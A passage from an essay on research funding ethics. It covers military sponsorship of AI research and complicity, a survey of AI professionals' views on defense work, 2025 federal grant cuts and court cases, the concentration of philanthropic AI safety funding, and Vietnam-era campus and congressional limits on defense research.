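His other reason comes from watching colleagues. In the Village Voice article, he describes a project that begins as acceptable research. When it's time to renew the grant, the program officer asks for a military example in the proposal. At the next renewal there is less money for pure research, but the laboratory can continue if it works on an application. Later its members visit commanders to show how the invention will help in the field. Students depend on the grant at each stage, so stopping is hard. This is a believable account of how a group could get from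 the theorem to the tuned detector without making a decision it thought was important. But it is only one man's impression of his colleagues and doesn't show how often this happens.

### Whether the money matters once results are public

If NSF had paid for the theorem, the contractor could still have used it, and its contribution to the strike would have been just as essential and just as indirect. An astrophysicist interviewed for Columbia Magazine's *Star Wars* says the military can take whatever it wants from openly published research, which leaves scientists "curiously complicit". Other governments can take it too, and an enemy could even use the testing tool to look for ways to fool the drone.

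The funding still affects blame in some ways. A defense sponsor usually explains what it wants, which makes a researcher's claim of ignorance less believable. It may also get rights to software that the research group never releases. On Kutz's account, accepting the sponsor's money can be part of joining its project, unlike publishing a paper that the military happens to read.

Some people object to being associated with the military at all. Steve Potter, a neuroscientist who wired living rat neurons to robots, refused military grants although he knew that the military could use his published work. He told the Village Voice that he didn't want the military to get credit for anything he achieved. He kept a note on his bulletin board with a dilemma from the philosopher John Passmore: anyone who takes money from the Office of Naval Research is cheating if they know the work will be useless to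 the Navy, and must take responsibility for the outcome if they know it will be useful. The dilemma leaves out the many researchers who don't know whether their work will be useful, and the outcome for those who do know might be good.

Horgan's *Should Scientists and Engineers Resist Taking Military Money?* recounts, for example, that a 1968 DARPA grant supported Gene Sharp's early research on nonviolent political change, and that Sharp's books later reportedly inspired movements that overthrew governments in Serbia and elsewhere. Sharp defended the grant by arguing that defense departments ought to pay for research into alternatives to violence. Taking military money for such work doesn't make a researcher complicit in weapons. Once results are public, the funding source matters mainly because it bears on what the researcher knew and what they took part in.

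### Weapons research and just wars

In *The Morality of weapons research*, Forge argues that engineers are responsible for the uses of the tools they design, including weapons, and have a duty not to provide the means to harm. The duty isn't absolute, but Forge rejects the usual argument that it doesn't apply to those who work only on defensive weapons, because no weapon is inherently defensive.

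Forge later developed this into a broader case that doesn't depend on pacifism. A state may be entitled to defend itself with the weapons it has, but research produces designs that last. The people who make them can't know who will use them or in which war, so the need for defense today isn't enough to justify the work. Forge's argument includes systems that support a weapon, so it would apply to the tuned detector. It wouldn't apply to the theorem, which isn't a design for harming anyone, and it probably wouldn't apply to the testing tool unless its developers adapted it to weapons.

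The philosopher Kenneth Kemp took nearly the opposite view in *Conducting Scientific Research for the Military as a Civic Duty*. The idea is most persuasive for a country under attack. If its citizens can have a duty to fight, it would be strange if its scientists could never have a duty to help them. The bioethicist Jonathan Moreno, whom Horgan discusses, also accepts that the United States may seek advantages over its enemies, and thinks that some new weapons could be more humane than bombs. Douglas Lackey's essay *Military Funds, Moral Demands* is about the individual scientist's responsibilities. Scientists still have these responsibilities if Kemp is right, because a citizen with a duty to help in a just war still has to judge whether a particular war is just.

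The justice of the war also matters in Lepora and Goodin's framework, because complicity requires a wrong. If the drone is used only for justified strikes, the makers of the tuned detector have contributed to no wrong, however closely they were involved. If the war is unjust, even accurate strikes on soldiers may be wrong. A 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams objects to university defense research on these grounds, citing illegal wars of aggression and the deaths of schoolchildren.

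How much a current war should affect the decision depends on when people will use the work. The tuned detector could be in service within a year or two, under much the same leaders, so their conduct is good evidence of how they would use it. The theorem may be useful for decades and to many governments. Someone who thinks the present wars are unjust therefore has a strong reason to refuse the detector contract but a much weaker reason not to prove the theorem. They might still refuse DARPA's money for the theorem, as Kuipers would.

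### What AI professionals said in 2020

Many people who work on AI seem to draw similar distinctions. *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) surveyed AI professionals at US companies for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Two years earlier, Google employees had protested against their company's work on Project Maven, a DoD program for recognizing objects in images.

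About 38% of respondents felt positive about working on DoD-funded AI projects, nearly 40% were neutral, and fewer than a quarter felt negative. When asked to give the most convincing reason to refuse in their own words, 59% mentioned harm, and some of them named particular uses such as autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The next most common reason was limits on research, such as restrictions on publishing. When respondents chose from a list of conditions that would make them more willing, the most popular was a global benefit such as humanitarian relief, and a majority also chose funding for basic research only. Just over 40% chose defensive applications, though Forge thinks weapons can't be classed as defensive.

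The survey also included an experiment in which each person read about one hypothetical contract. Of those offered a US disaster-relief project to predict extreme weather, 86% were willing to work on it, compared with 42% of those offered a project on augmented-reality headsets for US soldiers in battle. The groups had only 21 and 19 people, but the gap between humanitarian and battlefield work was statistically significant.

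The researchers emailed about 4,000 people between March and May 2020 and received 160 responses, a 4% response rate. Those who answered resembled the wider group in location and size of employer, but their opinions of DoD may have been quite different. They also worked in industry, so their answers don't represent the views of university researchers. They answered before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the release of ChatGPT, either of which could have changed many minds.

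Among respondents who felt positive about DoD work, 40% said a greater threat from foreign adversaries would make them more willing to do it, compared with 9% of those who felt negative. Of the negative group, 45% said they would be more willing if the work had no combat use.

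## Comparing defense, corporate and philanthropic money

A researcher who refuses defense money usually takes someone else's, and companies and foundations have their own interests. The same six questions apply to each source: who picks the topic, who can stop publication, how suddenly the money can end, how concentrated the funders are, whether the funder gains from a favorable result, and whether the research depends on access that someone can take away. In 2025, defense money changed most in how suddenly it could end.

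### How the government stopped grants in 2025

Until recently, federal agencies rarely ended research grants early. *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) cites testimony that NIH, the medical research funder, did so fewer than six times between 2012 and 2025.

The order also describes what happened to Eli Berman, a University of California researcher with a three-year DoD grant to model patterns of combat in the Israel–Gaza conflict. Halfway through, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research told him that the project no longer served the program's goals or DoD's priorities. An internal DoD spreadsheet gave an executive order on foreign aid as the reason, without explaining how the study counted as foreign aid. Berman had to let student assistants go and spend his time applying for other grants.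 Later that month, the defense secretary ordered an end to more than $360 million in grants on subjects such as diversity, climate change and social science.

Those cuts concerned the research itself, but in April the government froze money at whole universities over possible civil rights violations. Cornell received stop-work orders on more than 75 DoD grants. The grants supported research on robotics, superconductors and military safety, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s Cornell Funding Freeze Could Make U.S. Troops Less Safe*. Northwestern counted 100 stop-work orders on federal grants, some for robotics, and its leaders wrote in a letter that they had received no official explanation, according to the Daily Herald. A student there summed up the orders as "do not spend any more money, figure out what to do with your students" in The Daily Northwestern's *NU graduate projects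 receive stop-work orders from Department of Defense* (2025).

In a November 2025 settlement, Cornell agreed to pay $60 million and accept the Trump administration's interpretation of civil rights law, and it got back more than $250 million in research funding (Binkley, 2025, *Cornell University to pay $60M in deal with Trump administration*). The agreement, quoted in *Cornell University makes a deal, but not a compact*, lists DoD among the agencies whose terminated grants the government restored.

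This threat to independence came through the university, not the project. A Cornell roboticist with excellent results and a satisfied program manager could still have lost the money for seven months. University leaders also learned that a dispute unrelated to the research could stop their laboratories' work, which gives them a reason to discourage anything that might provoke one. Civilian federal grants were vulnerable too. The $584 million in research grants that the government suspended at UCLA that summer included grants from NSF.

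### Where the court cases stand

Researchers have done fairly well in court, but the protection is limited. In *Thakur v. Trump*, University of California researchers sued without their university. Judge Rita Lin first ordered NSF and two other civilian agencies to restore grants, and in September 2025 she extended the order to DoD, NIH and the transportation department. *Thakur v. Trump Litigation*, a timeline by Farella Braun + Martel, which represents the researchers, reports that in July 2026 DoD and four other agencies admitted that they had selected grants that "expressed, or were presumed to express, viewpoints disfavored by the Administration".

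In May, a federal appeals court upheld the part of Lin's first order protecting grants that agencies had cut because of their viewpoint, but reversed the part about terminations by form letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anti-DEI UC Research Grant Cuts Are Likely Unconstitutional* (2026). On November 16 the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal, according to the Daily Bruin's *Supreme Court will not hear Trump administration’s appeal regarding UC grant suspension* (2026). That appeal didn't cover the DoD order, though the same reasoning presumably applies to it.

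A grant for detecting backdoors doesn't express much of a viewpoint, so if DoD ended one with a form letter, the dispute would probably go to the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract cases against the government. Lin noted that this court can help only the parties to a contract, and a professor usually isn't one, so the university would have to decide to sue.

Harvard did sue over an institution-wide funding freeze. In September 2025 a judge found that the government had illegally retaliated against Harvard for rejecting its demands, and restored more than $2.6 billion. She also found that the research had little connection to the alleged discrimination against Jews (Casey and Thanawala, *Appeals court weighs judge’s authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts*, 2026). The government appealed, and at a hearing on October 5, 2026 it mostly argued that the terminations were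 contract disputes over which the judge had no authority (Harvard Magazine, *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts*, 2026). The appeals court had apparently not ruled by early December. If the government wins, the Court of Federal Claims will matter much more to everyone with a federal grant.

### What companies offer

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest compiled by a platform that also makes grants, describes several current offers from companies:

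- NVIDIA, the chipmaker, has committed computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years to research in the United Kingdom on the safety and security of AI agents.
- Mercor, which runs a platform for hiring experts, has a $5 million fund that pays for researchers' hours, access to commercial models and the time of its own experts. Applicants must be in the United States or the United Kingdom, and startups that sell AI training data can't apply.
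- Google DeepMind joined a British government agency and several philanthropic funders in offering up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting AI systems. Individual awards were for up to $1 million.

These cash sums are small. One award in the second cycle of DARPA and NSF's AI Forge program is about $1.5 million for a year, nearly a third of Mercor's whole fund. Corporate funds can also be short-lived. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, set up a safety fund of more than $10 million in 2023, but the fund has named no new grantees in 2026 and seems to be winding down.

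Companies often contribute more in computing power or access to their models than in money. A free allowance of either is useful, but a group that builds its experiments around one company's products may have to redo them if the company ends the arrangement. The risk is greatest with models that only the company can run, because it can retire a model or change the terms of use during a study, whereas it can't take back weights that researchers have already downloaded. Defense or foundation funding doesn't remove this dependence, since anyone who tests a closed model needs its owner's permission.

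Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared large technology companies' ties to academia with the tobacco industry's. They argue that the companies fund research to look socially responsible, to influence events and decisions at universities, to influence which questions individual scientists study, and to find sympathetic academics they can later use. They think these ties affect academia at every level, from institutions to individual researchers, and they want universities to discuss whether to accept the money and on what conditions.

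The last of the four is probably the hardest to notice, because a company can find a professor who already thinks its models are safe and pay for a bigger laboratory, without changing anyone's mind or interfering in the research. The Office of Naval Research could affect oceanography similarly by choosing whom to fund.

The comparison with tobacco shows what companies could do, but it's weaker evidence of how often AI companies do it. It's also imperfect, because an AI company has reasons to want safe models, while a cigarette company couldn't make its main product harmless. But even a company that wants safe models may not want an outsider to announce shortly before a release that its models are unsafe.

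### What happens when private money replaces federal money

The best evidence on openness comes from *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, in which the economists Babina, He and colleagues linked grants to patents, publications and careers for researchers at 22 universities. They examined what changed after a large, temporary cut in federal funding for a researcher's narrow field. Such a cut has little to do with the merits of any one laboratory, so the changes that follow are probably effects of the cut.

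After a cut in federal funding, researchers patented more but started fewer high-tech companies and published less, and the publications they lost tended to be of higher quality. Having less money could explain some of this. An earlier working paper, Babina, He and colleagues' *The Color of Money*, looked at the mix of funding instead and found that private money made up for a falling federal share. When the federal share was higher, people patented less and were more likely to stay in academia or start a high-tech company, while a higher private share made patents and jobs at established companies more likely. Babina and colleagues attribute this to private funders' incentives to keep the results for themselves.

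Someone who replaces a DARPA grant with a company's may therefore end up with less open research, even if they refused the defense money to protect openness. The evidence isn't specific to AI or defense, though. The data cover 2001 to 2016, according to Columbia Business School, and the main results combine DoD with civilian agencies. The data also provide little evidence about foundations, which have less to gain from owning a patent.

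### Coefficient Giving's share of philanthropy

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Manifund puts its giving at $409 million in 2025 and expects $1 billion in 2026. Adding up all the funders in the digest's main table gives these shares:

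2025: 409 / 566 = 72%

2026 (expected): 1,000 / 1,852 = 54%

Both figures are rough. Some money appears twice because one funder in the table gives to another, and the $1 billion is Coefficient's budget for catastrophic risks in general. The 2025 figure also includes an $85 million fund that isn't only for AI, and the share falls to 67% without it. But the public database behind the 2025 figure is incomplete.

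Coefficient's share is falling partly because of the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Manifund expects the foundation to give $250 million in 2026, though by November it had not published a list of its AI grants. Without the foundation, Coefficient's expected share would be 62%. So part of the new diversity in funding comes from a funder whose wealth depends on the success of an AI company.

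The number of funds also overstates the number of donors. Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended in its main 2026 round, and he is also backing Lightcone Commons, another new fund. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that giving from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation more than doubled. This makes the money less concentrated, but decisions about it are still as concentrated as before because the same staff advise on where it goes.

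*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the number of grantmakers in a field matters less than their size and how much grantees rely on them. According to the post, Coefficient gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other funder. This mostly matches the 2026 estimates, except for the OpenAI Foundation and the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy. If Coefficient cut its giving by a quarter, the other funders in the table would have to give about 29% more to make up for it.

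No one seems to have surveyed Coefficient's grantees about this. Their public comments would be a poor guide, since a group that gets most of its budget from one donor has a reason not to criticize that donor. Anonymous interviews by someone outside the field would be more informative.

Philanthropists can also change their minds quickly, and the First Amendment doesn't restrict them as it does a federal agency. In October 2026, three days after announcing its decisions, SFF withdrew its recommendation of a grant to the alignment researcher John Wentworth because it objected to some of his public statements. He kept an earlier, smaller grant that SFF had already paid. The Long-Term Future Fund, which used to give $5–6 million a year, closed in August. Its managers partly blamed friction within their institution over grants to individuals and policy work. Coefficient often makes longer commitments,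 such as three years of support for the training organization BlueDot Impact.

### The three sources side by side

| Test | Defense agencies | Companies | Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the topic | The agency, in its solicitation. Applicants mostly choose the method. | The company, in its call. Mercor lists areas such as interpretability and AI that escapes its test environment. | Often the funder, since Coefficient finds most grantees itself. Anyone can post a proposal on Manifund. |
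| Who can stop publication | Usually nobody, if the work is fundamental research. Otherwise a contracting officer may be able to. | It depends on the agreement. Babina and colleagues link private money to more patenting. | Probably nobody in most cases. A recent call from the Foresight Institute required open-source release. |
| How suddenly money can end | Within days, as at Cornell and Northwestern in 2025. | At the end of an award, or sooner if the agreement allows. The Frontier Model Forum's fund has stopped naming grantees. | Within days for money not yet paid, as with SFF. Some Coefficient grants last for years. |
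| How concentrated the funders are | DoD provides 44% of federal money for university computer science, through many separate offices. | No total exists, but few companies own leading models. | Coefficient gave about 72% in 2025 and may give 54% in 2026. |
| Whether the funder gains from a favorable result | Partly. DoD wants to find faults before it buys a system, but may be less keen after adopting one. | Yes. A good safety result helps to sell the model. | Usually not directly. The OpenAI Foundation, with its stake in OpenAI, is an exception. |
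| Whether access depends on goodwill | Yes for military data, and for any closed commercial model. | Yes, for free computing power and closed models. | Not on the foundation's, but grantees still need companies' permission to test closed models. |

A researcher whom DARPA rejects can try the Navy or the Army, where different people judge the proposal by different standards. A second opinion is harder to get at Coefficient, because its AI grant teams have about 43 people. But as 2025 showed, an order from above can make all of DoD's offices stop paying a university at once.

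The best source depends largely on the project. A company is a poor sponsor for a study of whether its own model deceives users, and DARPA might be a good one. For research on how governments could verify limits on military AI, a foundation is probably the safest choice.

### Defense money behind the other funders

Researchers who refuse DoD grants may still receive defense money. Some AI companies sell to the military, as Google did through Project Maven, and a safety grant from such a company comes partly from its defense revenue. The value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI also depends on the company's sales, which can include sales to the military.

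Defense is presumably a small part of most large companies' business, so "dependent" may be too strong. But a company that hopes for a big military contract could have a reason not to fund research that embarrasses the military. Someone who refuses defense money mainly to make a public statement, like Benjamin Kuipers, may not need to trace it through corporate funders. Someone who wants no benefit from military spending has a harder task with no obvious stopping point, because they would also have to consider most of their colleagues' salaries and buildings.

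A funder can at least limit its own sources of money. The Astralis Foundation, based in the United Kingdom and Sweden, accepts nothing from governments, major AI companies or those companies' employees. It has more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and still expected to raise about $100 million in 2026. Coefficient announced a narrower rule in October 2026. When it invests in an AI or biosecurity company, it normally gives the shares to a malaria charity, so it has no financial interest in the AI policies its grantees work on. The rule doesn't cover everything Coefficient's donors may own personally.

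### Mixing funders, capping shares and disclosing them

Mixing funders is the most common remedy, and it helps with sudden cuts if the funders are independent. A laboratory with grants from DARPA, NSF and the Department of Energy still depends on a single administration, and all three grants reach it through the same university. In April 2025, a foundation grant large enough to pay the students for six months would have been worth more than a grant from a second federal agency.

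A group with several sponsors also has to meet each sponsor's conditions. If one requires a review before publication and another requires the immediate release of code, the group has to separate the projects or negotiate. A question that none of the sponsors wants to study still goes unfunded.

A group could instead cap the share of its budget that comes from any one funder. Suppose it sets the limit at 40%, then takes 40% from Coefficient, 30% from SFF and 30% from a company. Moskovitz supplied 46% of SFF's main 2026 round, so if all of the Coefficient money is his and Tuna's, the couple's real share is

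40% + 0.46 × 30% = 54%

The cap therefore has to apply to the original donors, and a grantee often can't identify them.

Caps are also much easier for one group to adopt than for a whole field. If every AI safety group followed the 40% rule in 2026, together they could accept at most $568 million from Coefficient alongside the $852 million expected from the other funders, because 568 is 40% of 1,420. They would have to turn down about $432 million of Coefficient's expected giving. Independence might be worth that loss, but people who think advanced AI could soon cause a catastrophe are unlikely to accept it. A less strict rule would be for groups to keep enough money in reserve to last a year without their largest funder.

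Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt. A reader who knows that a company paid for a study of its own model can treat a favorable result with more caution. To be useful, the statement should list cash, free computing power and model access, with the amounts, and any right the funder has to review the paper. It should also name the donors behind a fund if the group knows them. Even a complete statement only helps readers judge completed research, since it doesn't reveal studies that a group never proposed because its main funder might have disliked them.

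## Limits set by universities and Congress in the Vietnam era

A research group can adopt caps and disclosure by itself. During the Vietnam War, people tried to impose much broader limits. Students and faculty wanted universities to end secret research and to convert or give up their weapons laboratories, and Congress restricted the research DoD could fund. Most of these efforts led to a new rule or separated a laboratory from its university, but much of the research continued elsewhere or under a new description.

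### MIT's research stoppage and the Draper Laboratory

The protest at MIT began when physics graduate students approached sympathetic professors, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Week 8 Reading Guide* (2019). They wanted scientists to stop research for one day, March 4, 1969, and discuss their responsibilities to society. Fifty years later, a participant recalled in Inside Higher Ed that the stoppage was at least a symbolic warning of how the country would suffer if scientists withdrew their support.

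Six weeks before the event, MIT's leaders still weren't sure who was sponsoring it, according to MIT's *Minutes of the Academic Council* (1969). Two groups eventually organized it: the mostly student Science Action Coordinating Committee and the new Union of Concerned Scientists, made up of faculty. The faculty group persuaded the administration to endorse a day of reflection, and students could attend it or strike. A book review on Bunk, a history website, argues that this endorsement greatly weakened the strike.

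The student committee's demands included divestment from MIT's two laboratories for classified research, Lincoln Laboratory and the Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed guidance systems for missiles and the Apollo spacecraft. A 22-member review panel recommended that spring that MIT keep both laboratories but shift their work toward domestic and social problems. In October the faculty voted for a similar compromise, under which the laboratories could continue much of their defense work but had to look for money for civilian research. MIT's president, Howard Johnson, doubted there would be enough, and warned that MIT might otherwise have to cut its ties with the laboratories completely. The Harvard Crimson (1969) reported both the vote and the warning.

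Few people were happy with the compromise. Charles Stark Draper, who had founded the Instrumentation Laboratory, challenged the new policy and then retired (The Harvard Crimson, *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy*, 1969). Activists obtained a private memo by his successor, Charles Miller, and said it proved that the conversion plan was "nothing but a fraud". Miller strongly denied this (Sternhell, *M. I. T. Labs to Continue War Research, Says NAC*, 1969). In November, 375 demonstrators tried to block the laboratory's entrances, and 200 to 300 police cleared them within half an hour (Sternhell, *Police Rout NAC Pickets in Protest*, 1969).

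In 1970 MIT announced that it would divest the laboratory, by then renamed after Draper. The laboratory became fully independent in 1973 and continued to design guidance systems for the Navy's submarine-launched missiles. The separation ended MIT's responsibility for this work, along with its power to convert the laboratory to civilian work. MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory, which still does defense research.

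### Stanford's sit-in and the sale of SRI

Stanford's dispute began in 1966, when the administration admitted that its electronics laboratories had been running a CIA-sponsored study of communications and surveillance for eight years. A faculty committee then spent a year examining classified projects on campus, found little evidence that secrecy had harmed academic values, and left the rules mostly unchanged (Stuart Leslie, *The Cold War and American Science*, 1993).

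Students then turned their attention to the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a nonprofit the university had founded in 1946 to do research for companies. SRI had lost money until it sought military contracts. By 1965 the government provided 82% of its revenue, and 78% of that was military, so the military supplied about 64% of the total. SRI's projects included research on chemical weapons and on counterinsurgency in Thailand.

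A committee of faculty and students disagreed about what Stanford should do with the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). The majority wanted to sell SRI to itself, with covenants against chemical weapons, counterinsurgency and other "morally offensive" research. Some members thought such vague promises were unenforceable, and that Stanford should get the best price and spend the money well. A radical minority wanted the university to take control of SRI and redirect its research, arguing that a sale would not change the research.

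On April 9, 1969, protesters occupied Stanford's Applied Electronics Laboratory, where the electronics group did most of its classified work. They used the laboratory's printshop to publish exposés and left after nine days, when the university's president threatened to suspend them. Later that month the academic senate effectively banned classified research from campus, which disqualified about $2 million in contracts.

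In May the trustees decided to sell SRI without covenants, arguing that restrictions would cripple a first-rate laboratory. The price was 1% of SRI's gross revenue, up to a total of $25 million. If SRI paid this every year on its 1969 revenue of $58 million, it would reach the limit in about 43 years.

One of the campus electronics laboratories closed that autumn. Twenty-five of its staff moved to SRI and took $800,000 in contracts with them, and six others went into business for themselves. Much of the research that Stanford had banned thus moved a couple of miles to an institute that Stanford was about to stop controlling, as the radical minority had expected a sale to allow.

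### What a ban on secrecy leaves out

Many of the protesters objected to the war, but Stanford's new rule restricted only classified research, so a professor could still accept an unclassified contract to improve a radar. After the ban, a group of graduate students organized a course on sponsored research and compiled a file on about 100 DoD contracts at Stanford. They noticed that professors described their work in terms of broad scientific questions, while DoD's contract monitors described narrower military uses for the same work. The Army's chief scientist told them that what counts as basic research is "in the eye of the beholder".

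Harvard already had a ban on classified research. Frederick Terman, a former Stanford provost who defended such research, said Harvard generally ignored violations because professors could do secret work as consultants or through joint programs with MIT. He had an obvious interest in making bans look hypocritical, but consulting is still a legitimate way around such rules, as at Carnegie Mellon.

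The bans affected teaching. The head of Stanford's electronics laboratories had said in 1966 that a third of the students there held security clearances. With classified projects gone, fewer students would do research they couldn't discuss with others in their department. Someone who objects to secrecy in universities could reasonably call that a success, even if all the research continued elsewhere.

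### The bombing at Wisconsin

In 1955 the federal government chose the University of Wisconsin as the site of the Army Mathematics Research Center. The center occupied three upper floors in a wing of Sterling Hall, above part of the physics department, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison (2017).

At 3:42 a.m. on August 24, 1970, antiwar militants who called themselves the New Year's Gang set off a bomb in a vehicle next to Sterling Hall. It killed Robert Fassnacht, a physicist working overnight, and injured four others (UW-Madison Department of Physics' *A somber remembrance marks the 50th anniversary of the Sterling Hall bombing*). Fassnacht didn't work for the Army center. Angry Bear's *Remembering the Bombing of Sterling Hall a Half Century Ago* (2020), written by the son of the center's director, notes that the bombers missed their target and hit the physics department. The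 Army kept funding the center into the 1980s.

### The Mansfield Amendment

Congress tried to limit DoD, the funder, rather than the universities. Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, wanted civilian agencies to pay for research that had no clear military purpose. Section 203 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-121* (1969), known as the Mansfield Amendment, barred DoD from spending the money that the act authorized for fiscal 1970 on any research project or study without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

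DoD never told its reviewers what those words meant. The Army's research office in Durham decided that a relationship was "apparent" if someone could explain it to a layperson. At Mansfield's request, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined how DoD had applied the law. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* reports that officials admitted the right phrases could make nearly any research sound relevant. The Navy had a category for projects that failed the test but could pass with a revised title or statement of objectives.

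The results depended heavily on who was judging. Of 200 Navy projects in general physics, the first reviewers rejected five and the final reviewers rejected 47. An Air Force committee rejected 88 astronomy projects, but a senior official later reinstated 73 of them because they might help with communications and surveillance.

| Agency | Basic research projects reviewed | Projects disqualified | Share |
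|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 | 4.1% |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 | 8.8% |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 | 8.0% |
| ARPA | 403 | 0 | 0% |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 6,629 | 434 | 6.5% |

The disqualified projects accounted for $8.8 million of fiscal 1970 money, about 2% of DoD's $379 million for basic research. Most of the $8.8 million was already committed or funded DoD's own laboratories, so the agencies canceled only $2.2 million of planned spending. The long-term loss was larger, because many of the projects had received money for ten years or more and would probably have continued.

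Some of the decisions are easy to defend. The Navy dropped a 14-year study of diet and tooth decay because most sailors don't serve long enough to benefit. The Air Force ended a study of whistling swan migration, which it had funded to prevent collisions with aircraft. But the Air Force also ended nearly all of its nuclear physics program, and the Army stopped funding work on Riemann surfaces, a topic in pure mathematics that it had supported for 16 years.

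Mansfield's plan needed a civilian agency to take over good research that DoD dropped. GAO noted that NSF's budget request for fiscal 1971 was higher partly for this reason, but didn't say by how much. In mid-1970 the Navy and Air Force were still leaving equipment with disqualified projects while they waited to see whether the institutions could find other funding. In 1972 NSF took over a group of university materials research laboratories that ARPA had supported since 1960. A few researchers hardly needed the help; one scientist who lost Air Force money for rabies research already had an NIH grant to study the same disease.

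Congress softened the test in October 1970. Section 204 of *Public Law 91-441* (1970) required only that research have "a potential relationship to a military function or operation", as judged by the secretary of defense. It is hard to think of a computer science project that would fail this test. The next section called for NSF to provide a larger share of support for basic research, but it only expressed the opinion of Congress and provided no money.

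### ARPA and artificial intelligence

The response of ARPA (renamed DARPA in 1972) mattered a great deal to AI, because ARPA and other parts of DoD provided most federal support for the field, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999).

ARPA found that all 403 of its projects complied with section 203. GAO was skeptical about some of them, including a $9.6 million project at two universities to develop computer tools for behavioral scientists, which seemed better suited to NSF. In its written justification, ARPA suggested that the tools could retrieve maps of harbors, help plan an airdrop of safe-conduct passes, or explain why a few fighter pilots in Korea had shot down so many planes. The tools might have had these uses, but ARPA seems to have thought of them after deciding to fund the project.

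Lawrence Roberts ran ARPA's computing office from 1968 to 1973. In *An Interview with Lawrence G. Roberts* (Norberg, 1989), he recalled that the amendment made more money available for applied research (category 6.2). He kept basic research (6.1) at roughly its existing level and put most of the growth into applied work. He also moved projects between the two categories, depending on what he could sell to Congress. His presentations on AI and speech understanding began to sound more military. When Norberg asked whether the projects really were more supportive of military needs, Roberts answered, "More than they were before they were restated."

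The amendment didn't shrink Roberts's office. He remembered its budget growing from about $15 million to $50 million. The figures Norberg showed him rose less, from about $18 million in 1967 to $28 million in 1971, perhaps because they left out a budget category. ARPA began sponsoring the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum at Stanford in 1965 and continued into the early 1970s (Aspray (1989), in *Edward Feigenbaum Interview*).

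ARPA changed the kind of work it wanted. Roberts told MIT to stop working on compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, because he didn't want to pay for 10% improvements. He preferred projects that could make a big difference and were two or three years ahead of what companies would fund. This upset university researchers, who expected to choose their own topics. Roberts presented the change mainly as his own judgment about how to make progress, though he said that pressure from Congress for more applied research also played a part.

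### Whether Congress or ARPA's managers caused the change

Eberhardt Rechtin, then ARPA's director, told Congress that he and his deputy began steering the agency toward military needs in late 1967, two years before the amendment. He said section 203 mostly repeated the standards they already used, except that ARPA now had to write down each project's military relevance.

Stephen Lukasik, Rechtin's deputy and later his successor, gave a similar account in an interview for DARPA (2007). He thought that by 1967 ARPA had done good work but hadn't passed enough of it on to people who could use it. The Pentagon's research chief told Rechtin to fix this, and people were talking seriously about abolishing the agency. Both men may have preferred to remember a management decision rather than an order from Congress, but Rechtin was speaking soon after the events.

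Histories differ in emphasis. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* attributes the changes in ARPA's computing office to both Congress and DoD, and quotes Alan Blue, an administrator there, who remembered that "the political and budget climate changed". *Resurgent Militarism in Academia*, from the radical scientists' magazine Science for the People, treats the amendment as a real constraint on what DoD could fund.

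The timing suggests that ARPA's managers mattered more than the amendment. They changed direction before it passed, and Congress had dropped its strict wording within a year. Roberts said the computing budget fell for a few years after he left, but he blamed new directors and successors who had trouble selling the work. By then the strict wording had been gone for about three years. The amendment probably made it harder to resist a change that was already under way.

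### How the amendment brought research closer to the military

Mansfield wanted less of American science to depend on the military. His amendment pushed some projects out of DoD's budget, but it also put pressure on the researchers who stayed. Before 1970, one mathematician had kept an Army grant for 15 years largely on his reputation, and the Army had renewed it eight times, apparently without considering its relevance to the Army. After section 203, ARPA required a statement of military relevance in every request for a new or extended project, and the Navy reviewed new and renewed contracts for relevance. GAO added to the pressure in another report, arguing that loosely related research left the Air Force with less money for research closer to its mission.

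These statements could be harmless paperwork, like the "military relevance" document that Briscoe's oceanography group found at ONR. At ARPA, they seem to have influenced the work somewhat. Roberts found it valuable to have a military customer when he was selling a program, and his staff worked with an Army group on packet radio, an early form of wireless networking. Researchers who needed a military justification every year also had a reason to choose problems that were easy to justify in military terms.

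The university bans removed secret projects from campus, which were often the most military ones, while section 203 removed the projects with the least connection to the military. A professor affected by both could still take DoD money for unclassified research, as long as someone could state its military purpose. Science for the People saw an advantage in this, because it made the research's connection to the military easier for critics to examine. But the magazine noted that the controversy over academic military research began to fade in the mid-1970s.

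## Civil clauses at German universities

A *civil clause* (Zivilklausel) is a rule in a German university's statutes, or in a state's law, that commits research to civilian or peaceful purposes. It covers more than the bans on classified research that American universities adopted in the Vietnam era, because it concerns the purpose of the work rather than its secrecy. Even an unclassified contract to make a drone's image classifier harder to fool could easily violate one.

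The University of Bremen adopted the first civil clause in 1986. Kaya (2026) writes in *Kassels Studierende stellen sich gegen die Kriegsmaschine* that more than 70 German universities and research institutions now treat such a clause as binding, and that all research there must serve peaceful purposes only. But the clauses vary, and some mostly appeal to researchers' sense of responsibility.

### State laws and university statutes

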